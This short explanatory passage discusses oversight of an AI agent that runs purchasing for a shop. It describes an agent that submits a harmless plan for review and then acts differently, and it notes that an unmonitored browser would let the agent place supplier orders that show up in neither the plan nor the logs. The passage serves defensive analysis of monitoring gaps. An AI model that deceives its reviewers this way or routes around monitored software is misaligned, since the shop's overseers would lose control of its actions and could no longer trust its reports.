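An agent could also submit a harmless plan for checking and then do something else. Translating the plan more accurately would not reveal this. The shop would have to compare the plan with records that the agent can't edit, such as the payment software's log, or check every action as the agent requests it. Either method covers only the software that the shop monitors. If the agent can reach a supplier's website through an unmonitored browser, it could place an order there that appears in neither the plan nor the log.
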